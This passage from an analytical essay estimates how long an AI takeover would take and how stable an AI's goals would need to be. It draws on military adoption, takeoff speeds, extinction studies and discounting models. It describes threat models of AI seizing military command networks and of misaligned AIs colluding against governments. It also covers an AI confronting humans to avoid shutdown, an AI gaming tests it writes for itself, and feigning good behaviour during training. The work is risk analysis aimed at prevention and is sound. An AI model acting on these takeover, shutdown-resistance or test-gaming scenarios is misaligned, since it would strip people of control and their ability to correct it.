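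George Hotz bases his objection on his experience making hardware. His company, comma, sells a product about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he lists what goes wrong: a supplier sends the wrong part, a component falls short of its specification or fails at random after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the soldering oven. He thinks these problems are manageable, but that human slowness is rarely why they take so long. A boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved.

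These figures let us estimate D. Any plan that needs a newly made chip takes at least three months, however fast the AI is. For a three-month plan, the half-life rule implies that an AI's goal would need a half-life of about 20 months to have a 90% chance of lasting throughout.

An AI might avoid some of these delays. Hotz mentions that a buyer can pay for air freight instead of waiting for the boat. An AI with access to existing computers might not need new chips. It could also order parts for several designs at once and discard the ones that failed. But any plan that did need new chips would still require the three months in the factory, because the steps have to happen in order and each takes a fixed amount of time.

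Hotz's list of faults also challenges the premise that a good designer needs few tests. A designer can predict that a chip might warp, but it is hard to predict that a supplier will send the wrong part in a particular shipment. In the discussion of *Contra EY*, a commenter identified the crux as how well an AI could simulate physical systems. An AI with perfect simulations would not need real-world research, but if its simulations fell below some high level of accuracy, it would need people or machines to run experiments for it.

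Nobody knows where that level lies, and it probably differs between technologies. The space probes in MIRI's comparison show that engineers can get complicated machines to work with few full trials, but those engineers rely on decades of measurements of materials and components that other people have already tested. An AI would have those measurements for familiar technologies but would need to make its own for a radically new one.

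Hotz also mentions a novel in which an AI takes over abruptly after discovering a trick of quantum physics that lets it rearrange matter. He says no such trick exists, and sums up his view as "You cannot take over the world with tokens" (tokens are the units of text that language models produce). MIRI's argument relies on better engineering under the known laws of physics, so it doesn't require such a discovery. And an AI's text could have physical effects if people followed its advice or machines executed its commands.

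### Would armed forces hand over control?

Steckler distinguishes three ways an AI could acquire enough military force. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten armed forces into standing down. Building its own would involve the delays that Hotz and Kaveh describe. Taking control of existing weapons might be much faster, and Steckler examines this route most closely.

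The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases in some 80 countries and territories. People operate its equipment, which is generally under physical guard and off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that an AI in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it.

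Before an AI could seize such a force in an afternoon, the military would have to replace much of this equipment with systems that an AI could command. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, thinks it eventually will. In *Could a company overpower nations*, she argues that each country's military will come to depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries. Companies are likely to train these systems in similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

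If governments had already built an army and put an AI in charge of it, the AI would not need to build one, ship it or break into it. This is the most important reply to the argument for a physical floor.

Steckler answers that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. The US Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, he adds that the Army spent twelve years replacing its fitness test. He sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds, including technical problems, bureaucracy, testing and making new systems work with old ones.

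The technical barriers are considerable. The best object-recognition models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A small, cheap drone cannot carry the sensors, batteries and processors that a self-driving car can, and even Waymo's cars rely on remote human operators in difficult situations.

War could speed up adoption. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes a possible "battlefield singularity", when fighting becomes too fast and complex for humans to keep up. He expects competition to push militaries towards removing people from decisions, though he doesn't think they necessarily want to. Steckler agrees that a total war with an equal opponent would lower most barriers. He thinks some would remain, because the United States would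 need to replace Chinese drone components, for which no alternatives yet exist, and massively expand its manufacturing.

Steckler's own evidence suggests that software spreads much faster than hardware. Maven, a system that helps the US military select targets, raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, according to an official he cites. Adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. Steckler points out that processing more targets did not bring strategic success in Iran. But a system that officers consult on every target may still matter for a takeover, even if every aircraft has a pilot, because an AI that influences what officers believe can influence what they order.

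Some of the hardware is also becoming less dependent on human operators. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still required at least one human pilot. But *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in which the operators could not control the drones after launch. The software guiding the drones had learned to target fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

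The attack shows that a military will give up control over a weapon in flight, but not that a general-purpose AI could have taken that control. A drone that flies without a communications link is hard for an enemy to jam and just as hard for a rogue AI to redirect, so the AI would have had to alter the software before launch. Autonomous weapons therefore create an opening for a rapid takeover mainly when many of them share a command network or a software supplier.

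Stefan Torges of the research organisation Forethought examines that arrangement in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026). Today, no single hack or illegal order can turn a whole military, partly because officers and soldiers are expected to use their own judgement in narrow circumstances. If autonomous systems replaced them, a single hack, coup plotter or misaligned AI at the top might turn a decisive share of the force.

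Torges recommends that militaries borrow safeguards from nuclear command. They could authenticate orders cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and require more than one party to approve the use of force. He expects commanders to welcome measures that protect their control and resist those that constrain it. Limiting the reach of each part would lengthen a takeover. An AI that could otherwise have seized the whole force with one command would have to compromise many separate systems, which means more decisions, more chances of discovery, or more copies that all have to keep the same goal.

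It is hard to say how long the hand-over will take. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and suggests ten years as a naive estimate for AI, which has spread faster so far. It could take less time, because an AI can help organise its own adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the view that advanced AI will spread slowly. Steckler's examples are a good reason to expect the military to adopt AI more slowly than the average employer, particularly with equipment.

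Slow adoption of AI delays when a takeover in hours becomes possible, but it doesn't lengthen the takeover after that. Humans would carry out the adoption for their own reasons, so an AI that formed its aim only after the hand-over would not need to sustain a goal while adoption was under way.

### Years of progress per year

If humans have not handed over enough, the AI needs better technology, and the delay depends on how fast technology can improve. The usual term for this speed is "takeoff", which Bostrom defined by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra calls both ends of that interval slippery and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead.

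She measures progress against the average pace over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes AI automates all intellectual work in these fields sometime in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into each calendar year after that.

Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. It then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI can improve that quickly only after automating the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, so the world becomes unrecognisable over years. The third view is that there will be no takeoff, and AI will make research only modestly faster or just keep it from slowing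 down. She suspects that most people who doubt the danger hold this view.

Her measure can be turned into a delay. If a plan requires K years of progress at the old pace, and technology advances r of those years per calendar year, the delay is

D = K / r

The table below uses K = 30, based on Kokotajlo's guess about the lead needed in the industrial age. It assumes that the AI's opponents make no progress in the meantime and leaves out every other delay. The rates illustrate the three views and are not Cotra's own estimates.

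| Rate of progress (r) | View it illustrates | Delay | Half-life needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No takeoff | 30 years | 197 years |
| 20 | Slow takeoff | 18 months | 10 years |
| 1,000 | Fast takeoff | 11 days | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | Very fast takeoff | 26 hours | 1 week |

The choice of r changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, about as much as the doubling time did in the example of machines that copy themselves. Batteries and robots improve through tests, parts and factories, so choosing a rate of 1,000 means assuming that AI has found a way round most of the problems on Hotz's list. Someone who agrees with Hotz will choose a low r, and someone persuaded by MIRI's space-probe argument will choose a high one. Cotra's measure sums up this physical dispute in one number, which makes it easier to state and, in time, to check against progress in those fields.

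The table leaves out the time needed to make and distribute the new technology. If a design took 26 hours but production required new chips that took three months to make, the total delay would be three months and a day. Better technology would shorten production as well, though probably not at the same rate.

The least realistic assumption is that opponents make no progress. If everyone has access to similar AI, then at a rate of 1,000 the defenders get new technology as fast as the attacker does. An AI gains an advantage from a high rate combined with exclusive access. In *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another, and that a lead of the same few months could mean a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly sped up AI research.

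In a discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, critics made the related objection that it relies on a very fast takeoff. They argued that if AI systems about as good as humans existed for several years before superintelligence, those systems would already be at work in the world when superintelligent ones arrived. One commenter thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay doubted that this would change the overall conclusion. A slower takeoff would still matter a good deal for the required window, because it lengthens the delay and strengthens the opposition.

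### Which delays would a larger margin shorten?

The capability margin includes access, which humans largely supply. It therefore helps to separate what the AI gains through its own speed, skill and number of copies from the access people have already given it.

| Source of delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Designing and testing new technology | Mostly the AI's ability: better predictions mean fewer tests |
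| Gaining money, accounts and cooperation | The AI's ability or earlier hand-over |
| Replacing crewed, offline equipment with systems an AI can command | Mostly human decisions, though an AI could encourage them |
| Each test, journey or production run | Neither, beyond what better methods or more money allow |

An AI with only a moderate advantage in skill could openly seize power within hours if governments had already connected most of their force to systems it controlled. It would need no new technology, and its orders would arrive in seconds. An AI with an enormous advantage but no such access would first have to invent or build things, or persuade people. That might take days or weeks on the fast view of takeoff, and would take months or years on the slow view. It could succeed within hours only if it found a way to use existing equipment or people that nobody had guarded against.

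MIRI's argument makes it unwise to rule out such a route, but it gives no positive reason to think one exists for every sufficiently intelligent AI. Steckler's evidence makes a seizure in hours look unlikely with the armed forces of 2026. It is less reassuring about later forces, because it describes how militaries equip themselves now and how slowly they have changed in the past. The time an AI would need may shrink most because of decisions that people make for ordinary military and commercial reasons, well before any AI tries to take over.

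## When can the AI stop pursuing the plan?

An AI that gained command of the world's armies in an afternoon might still have years of work ahead of it. It would have to stop people from taking control back and, if people still ran the power stations, keep them working. The required window therefore depends on where the plan ends as well as on how long the seizure takes. If the AI had to hold its position for three years after a two-day seizure, the goal half-life needed for a 90% chance of success would rise from about 13 days to nearly 20 years.

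A plan could end at any of three points.

| End point | What the AI must keep doing until then |
|---|---|
| Humans can no longer regain control | Guard its weapons, networks and human helpers, and block rival AIs |
| The AI can sustain its own hardware and power supply | Keep people working for it, or build machines to replace them |
| Humans are extinct | Reach every surviving community, or make the planet uninhabitable |

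Only the first is necessary for a takeover. An AI could stop there and never kill anyone, or it could leave people to run its power stations indefinitely.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people trying to prevent a takeover should worry about the day they can no longer prevent it. That day could come years before an AI is visibly in control.

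He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developers' laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and competitors will soon release their own versions. Even if the conquest then takes years, he wrote, "it's already game over". In another, weaker AIs spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can gather the political support to slow them down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously.

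The profitable economy and the ruined public debate don't require any AI to have a plan, so the point of no return can pass before the period in which an AI must pursue one has begun.

A critic replied that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening, just as when it becomes too late to catch a falling ball with a net depends on how strong the net is. The critic also doubted that influence over the future vanishes at any identifiable moment. Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative to a particular group and its current influence, and he offered to call the idea a "clarifying toy model". He didn't think this changed his argument, and his original post had already allowed for a gradual loss of control over several years.

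The AI can stop pursuing its plan without putting the takeover at risk only once humans could not recover even if it stopped. This may be later than Kokotajlo's point of no return, which is when people lose their chance to prevent a takeover, assuming that events continue on their course. An AI might pass that point and lose interest in its plan a few days later, while humans still control most of the world and could recover.

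### Holding on to control

Humanity's last resorts against a rogue AI look weak at present. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2025) examined three options: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent to fight the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was a reliable solution, and each risked catastrophic collateral damage.

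Deciding to use them would take time too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response to the president.

An AI that had copied itself around the world might therefore become unstoppable within days. But these last resorts are meant for an AI that is still active. If its copies stopped hiding and defending themselves, ordinary administrators could delete many of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades incidents on a scale whose top level, 5, means that corrective measures no longer work. Its description of Level 5 still includes "limited containment options", so reaching that level would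 not by itself make the loss of control permanent.

People might also keep the ability to switch an AI off but choose not to use it. *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, when people could still turn the systems off in theory but lack the geopolitical will. It includes the objection that political will can come back, which makes "no return" a strange description. An AI in this position would have to remain useful, popular or feared for as long as people could switch it off. That could take more persistence than a military seizure, because one bad year might change people's minds.

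The AI could reduce its need to keep pursuing the plan by removing the means humans would use to regain power. It might disarm every army, dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and take over the training of new AI systems. Regaining power would then be much harder, but surviving humans would presumably rebuild eventually if nothing opposed them. As long as people exist, permanent disempowerment requires something that keeps them from rebuilding. This might be the original AI, a successor with other goals, or even fairly simple automatic defences that somebody or something maintains.

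### Could an AI keep running without human industry?

Anything that kept humans subdued would need electricity and working computers. Two commenters disagreed online about how long an AI's hardware would last without human maintenance.

The sceptic argued that if human society collapsed, the power grid would fail within days and the AI would lose power within about two weeks. Its robots and chips would depend on supply chains that no longer existed. An AI that brought down civilisation before automating the economy might need 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild, because it would have little computing power and people would have used up the most accessible resources.

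His opponent asked him to imagine that everyone on Earth dies at once. One AI survives, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The robots could scavenge more of both from houses and data centres, and each additional chip and panel would run another copy of the AI. They could also build more robots from spare parts. In time, the copies could make chips with electron beams, a slow method that needs much simpler machines than today's factories use. Without having to compete on cost, the AI could make up for the slow speed by running millions of these machines.

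The sceptic had not realised that the solar panel would work without the grid. Once he did, he accepted that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully. An AI that fits on one chip could therefore plausibly survive indefinitely. A few rooftop panels would not power an AI that needed a data centre, and the sceptic had a higher estimate than his opponent of how much computing power the first AI systems powerful enough to matter would need.

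Rebuilding from scavenged parts would probably take decades, and the AI would have to learn to make chips before the old ones wore out. A goal would have to be very stable to last that long, but rebuilding depends less than most long projects on the goal staying the same. Almost any goal requires electricity, so an AI whose goal had changed would still have a reason to repair its solar panels. It would, however, have to retain its skill and its wish to keep operating.

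The sceptic thought that automating enough of the economy was the hard part of a takeover, and killing people the easier part. An AI with a choice would do better to keep human industry running until it had replacements, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, where building robots takes years. During those years, the AI would need its human workers, and they would still have some means of resisting. A strike by workers at enough power stations would threaten it in a way that a street protest would not. Its control would be permanent only if it could prevent such strikes or survive them.

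### Why extinction takes longer

Extinction dominates public discussion of AI risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Extinction is the most demanding of the three end points for a plan, and its exact definition matters. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "all or almost all humans", while RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts only the death of every human being.

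Vermeer, who led that study, summarised it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove its hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed an AI that wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could do so through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate.

Nuclear weapons were the least plausible route. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

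The team considered disease a plausible threat but could not determine how likely it was to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A pathogen would have to kill about 99.99994% of 8 billion people to leave only 5,000 survivors. A combination of pathogens might come close, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

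Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move as far as the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could kill everyone, if an AI had them made without attracting attention. The study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), called this "a true extinction threat" but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in carrying it out.

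The team found that for any of these routes, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is necessary because killing the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. The team noted that, at present, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

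RAND concluded that such threats would develop slowly enough for people to respond. This is most convincing for greenhouse gases. An AI that secretly produced 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to make 300 million tonnes, and inspectors could discover it at any time. The conclusion is less convincing for disease, since Vermeer himself thinks an AI could spread pathogens rapidly around the world. Finding the survivors would be the slow part, and by then there might be no government left to respond.

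### An AI already in control need not hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had chosen the wrong test. An attacker seldom takes over a country by killing everyone in it. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. If an AI gained control in a similar way, it could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

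The reply shows that RAND's findings don't set a minimum for what disempowerment would require. The 800,000 survivors of RAND's hypothetical pandemic would have little chance of governing a world that an AI already controlled. Humans could also lose control before an AI completed any of RAND's extinction plans.

It also weakens RAND's argument that slow preparation would give people time to respond, because that time helps only while people still have the power to act. Vermeer compares the greenhouse gases needed with the plastic that people produce each year, and the gases would weigh less. An AI that openly controlled an industry that large could make the gases within a year, because it would no longer have to hide them.

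But the Rotterdam example does not show that control would last. The Netherlands surrendered within a week of the German invasion, yet Germany had to occupy it for five years and then lost it to the Allies. A brief shock can force a surrender, but keeping control afterwards can take years of effort. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside powers to fear, although it might face rival AIs or copies of itself that had changed sides.

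Unlimited time is also less useful to an AI with unstable goals. If its goals had a half-life of one year, the chance that it still wanted human extinction after ten years would be about one in a thousand. Only an AI with very stable goals could postpone extinction for centuries and still count on carrying it out.

Extinction might still happen without anyone pursuing it. RAND found that the three routes it studied would not plausibly kill everyone unless someone intended that outcome, but it did not base that finding on a world in which machines ran industry for their own purposes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, the planet would eventually warm by tens of degrees. An AI that wanted only more energy could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable. It would have to keep expanding its industry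 for a long time but would not need to keep any goal concerning humans.

### What if the goal changes after the seizure?

Suppose an AI takes over to increase the value of an investment fund, and five years later its successors care only about proving theorems. The takeover has achieved nothing for the fund, but humans still have no say in their future, and the change of goal doesn't help them if the successors keep guarding their power. An AI may therefore need to keep its goal for much less time to disempower humanity than to achieve that goal.

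Drift after the seizure could still protect people by discouraging the attempt. An AI that expected its successors to abandon its goal would have less to gain from taking over, so Carlsmith's incentive condition would be harder to meet. This requires the AI to foresee the drift and to care about what happens after the seizure. An AI that wanted power immediately, for its own sake, would have no such reason to hold back.

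A successful takeover would also remove some of the original hazards, because human developers could no longer retrain or replace the AI. The AI would still have difficulty passing on its goal. As *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* recounts, a misaligned AI that wanted to build a successor would have to solve the alignment problem itself, in secret. After a takeover, it could work openly and more slowly, or it could decline to build successors and accept being less capable. Neither option protects it from gradual changes in its existing copies.

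If those copies drifted separately, they might come into conflict. If 100 copies shared control of the world and each had a 1% chance per year of turning against the others, the chance that none would do so within ten years would be only about 1 in 23,000. The loyal copies might easily defeat a single rebel, but they would have to keep watching for more.

A war among AIs might not help humans. One side might recruit humans, as the Spanish recruited local enemies of the Aztecs, but those allies ended up under Spanish rule. The fighting could also destroy what people need to survive.

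Goal drift could restore human control more directly if the AI came to want humans in control. This is possible, since Amodei observes that current models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives. But most goals are easier to achieve with power, so an AI whose goals drifted at random would probably still have a reason to keep it.

People might have a better chance if the AI became passive, like the agent in Wang and colleagues' study that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Defences would fall into disrepair, and nobody would stop people from restarting factories or building new computers. Whether they could govern themselves again would depend on how many people had survived, what equipment and knowledge they still had, and whether another AI was ready to replace the first.

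## Does a larger margin reduce the patience an AI needs before it acts?

An AI can need two kinds of patience before it attempts a takeover. It must care about results far enough ahead to find the attempt worthwhile, and if it is still too weak to win, it must wait until it is stronger. A faster takeover requires less concern for the future, but an AI that won't be able to win for another year must still wait that year, even if the takeover itself would then take only an afternoon.

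### Caring far enough ahead

*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* describes a case similar to Carlsmith's coding AI, which had only ten minutes. In this case, an AI must fetch a coffee within five minutes and has no time to take over the world first. Carlsmith also imagines someone who wants to spend the coming week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but the hacking and building would keep them away for a month. They would probably stay at home and accept a little uncertainty about the paperclip.

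A large enough margin could change both decisions. An AI with five minutes to get coffee would still have three minutes left if it could take over in two. If a takeover lasted an afternoon, the paperclip-maker would miss only that afternoon with their family.

An AI with no deadline and nothing better to do may still discount the future, which means that it values a result less the longer it has to wait. Suppose a successful takeover is worth V to the AI on the day it succeeds, and its best alternative is worth B today. If the AI discounts at a rate r per day, a takeover that lasts T days is worth V × exp(−rT) today. Treating both outcomes as certain, the AI prefers the takeover if that is more than B. The longest takeover worth attempting is therefore

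T = ln(V/B) / r

At a discount rate of 1% a day, an AI that values success ten times as highly as its best alternative would accept a takeover lasting up to about 230 days. If it valued success only twice as highly, its limit would be about 69 days.

| Value of success relative to the alternative (V/B) | Limit at 0.1% a day | Limit at 1% a day | Limit at 10% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 693 days | 69 days | 7 days |
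| 10 | 6.3 years | 230 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 691 days | 69 days |

The discount rate affects the limit more than the value of success does. Raising that value a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, only triples the limit, while cutting the discount rate to a tenth multiplies the limit by ten.

A shorter takeover would be worthwhile for a wider range of AIs. If V/B is 2, a one-year plan is worthwhile only for an AI that discounts the future at less than 0.19% a day, while a two-day plan is worthwhile for an AI that discounts it at up to 35% a day.

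An AI whose goal would take a long time to achieve would still have little reason to attempt a takeover, however quickly it could win. If it discounts the future at 1% a day, a project that would take ten years after the takeover is worth practically nothing to it today.

The limits also fall if the attempt might fail. If the AI succeeds with probability P and otherwise gets nothing, PV replaces V in the formula. At even odds, the limit of 230 days falls to 161, and an AI that values success only twice as highly as the alternative gains nothing even from an instant attempt. If failure also left the AI worse off by five times the value of B, the 161-day limit would fall to 92 days.

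A risk that accumulates daily has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Adding the daily hazard of 1 in 180 from the earlier worked example raises the effective discount rate from 1% to about 1.56% a day, which shortens the limits from 230 and 69 days to 148 and 45 days.

A larger margin might also improve the AI's alternatives to takeover. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argued that a powerful AI could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips. As a takeover became easier, it might also offer less advantage over compromise, and even an easy takeover could leave the AI with slightly fewer paperclips than compromise would. Another commenter thought that peaceful alternatives would be worth almost nothing to an AI whose values hardly overlapped with ours.

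This disagreement mainly affects whether V exceeds B. If V is not greater than B, no takeover is worthwhile, however short. When V is greater, their exact ratio makes only a modest difference to how long the AI would be willing to persist.

### A model of confrontation with humans

The threat of being switched off could give an AI a reason to act even if it had no use for more power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward in each time step. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. While it cooperates, humans switch it off with probability p in each step. Its expected reward from cooperating forever is

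1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The AI can instead confront the humans. It then pays a cost C and earns nothing in that step, but it always wins and can never be switched off afterwards. Confrontation is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, so the AI gains from it only if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

| Discount factor (γ) | Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Highest cost worth paying (C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 steps of reward |
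| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 steps of reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | Below zero |

The short-sighted AI in the last row would not confront humans even if the cost of confrontation were zero, because it would lose one step's reward to protect a future it hardly values. With zero cost and a 1% chance of shutdown, an AI confronts humans only if its γ is above about 0.91. The model doesn't fix the length of a step, so an AI with a γ of 0.99 might be planning for the next few minutes or the next few centuries.

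Saklakov assumes that the AI wins with certainty in a single step, which amounts to an overwhelming margin. Without that assumption, the model can be combined with the formula for the longest worthwhile takeover. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, a future free from shutdown is worth about twice as much as cooperation. If the only drawback of a takeover were that the AI received no reward until it won, the AI would accept a takeover lasting up to 68 steps. If humans could also shut it down during the attempt, the limit would be 34 steps.

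In this model, the AI's only gain from a takeover is protection from shutdown. Reducing the chance of shutdown, p, from 1% to 0.1% cuts the largest loss the AI would accept to take over from 48.75 to about 8. A capability margin that made the AI hard to switch off would therefore weaken its motive for a takeover as well as making confrontation easier. An AI that wanted more resources would still have a reason to take over.

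Saklakov makes the broader claim that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to prevent its own shutdown, based on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and discusses Turner's among them. The thresholds in the table follow directly from the rewards the model assumes, so they don't depend on those theorems.

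In the model, the AI has no reason to wait, so if confronting humans is worthwhile at all, it should do so immediately. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or easier, as it would for an AI whose margin is growing.

### Do language models discount the future?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured discounting in language models by asking them to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward V that arrives after T days is worth V/(1 + kT). As the delay grows, the reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

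On this curve, the longest worthwhile takeover is (V/B − 1)/k days. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found k below 0.005 in small language models, compared with about 0.013 in humans. An AI with k at 0.005 that valued success ten times as highly as its alternative would accept a takeover lasting up to nearly five years. At the human rate, its limit would be just under two years.

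Hyperbolic discounting can also make an AI abandon a plan without any change in what it wants. Suppose an AI with the human discount rate can either collect a harmless reward worth 1 on day 100 or complete a takeover worth 2 on day 200. On day 0 it prefers the takeover, because it values the takeover at 0.56 and the harmless reward at 0.43. By day 100 it values the harmless reward at 1 and the takeover, which is 100 days away, at 0.87, so it switches to the harmless reward. It would not have switched if the takeover finished on day 101. A wide margin could therefore prevent this kind of reversal by shortening the takeover. The reversal never happens under a constant discount rate.

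These measurements are weak evidence of what an AI would do with real power. A model has no use for $1,000, and its answer may reflect what a sensible person would choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not respond to delays and rewards as discounting predicts.

A model may also be short-sighted because it never considers the later consequences of its actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this limited planning from discounting, and adds that a model may look ahead in some decisions and not in others, which no single discount rate can describe. An AI that was short-sighted because of limited planning might become more patient as its planning improved.

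Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could respect a deadline, as Carlsmith's coffee-fetching AI would have to. They offered each model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. About half the time, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time, although some smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Leading models can therefore usually tell whether an action will produce results in time, but this ability is separate from how much weight they give to later results.

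### Do useful AIs need long-term goals?

Carlsmith considers the AI's time horizon a weak point in the classic argument for expecting AI takeover. Companies will want AIs that can pursue results such as profit over a year or so, but this doesn't imply that the AIs will care about the whole future of the universe.

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the most useful AIs need not have long-term goals. They expected AI to surpass people at tasks whose results people can check soon afterwards, such as writing software. An AI with long-term goals would then have to compete against humans aided by powerful AIs with short-term goals, and Barak and Edelman doubted that it would have a decisive advantage.

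Barak and Edelman based part of their argument on how companies train AI. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test, accept a low score today and collect easy rewards from then on. They thought it would not do so if its training had rewarded each task separately. Similarly, GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word, could have made its text very predictable by repeating "blah" forever, but it did not sacrifice accuracy on the first few words to do so.

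Barak and Edelman also argued that intelligence helps less with distant outcomes. Sophisticated weather models far outperform simple averages over a few days, but lose their advantage over longer periods because small uncertainties grow. They expected the same in business and politics, and therefore expected an AI engineer to outperform human engineers by more than an AI chief executive would outperform human ones.

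A commenter on LessWrong described how short-term training could lead to longer-term goals. An AI might learn to make its work look good when someone checks it, while the problems appear later. Its company could respond by judging the work over longer periods, which would train the AI to care about later results. The commenter suggested that long-term goals could also arise by accident. An AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, so that training would not change the goal. Someone who responded called this speculative but plausible.

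The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with weather. She argued that weather varies within limits, but resources and technology can keep growing, so random events won't necessarily erase an early advantage.

Another commenter argued that even if AI had no advantage in long-term planning, a superintelligent AI would make short plans that used its other skills, such as hacking into computers and spreading copies of itself.

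Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the size of the margin. They counted taking over the world as a long-term goal because they expected it to involve setting up companies, winning election campaigns and building secret laboratories. If an AI could take over in an afternoon, that would be a short-term task by their definition, and the unpredictability of events years away would hardly matter. Their argument is more reassuring about an AI with a narrow margin, which would need the long plan they describe.

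Their point about training still applies to a short takeover, since an AI that cares only about today's task needs a reason to think taking over would help with it. But they wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains an AI through rewards, had worked mainly in games. Companies now use it to train agents on long programming tasks, so training less reliably produces short-term goals than it did then.

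### The treacherous turn

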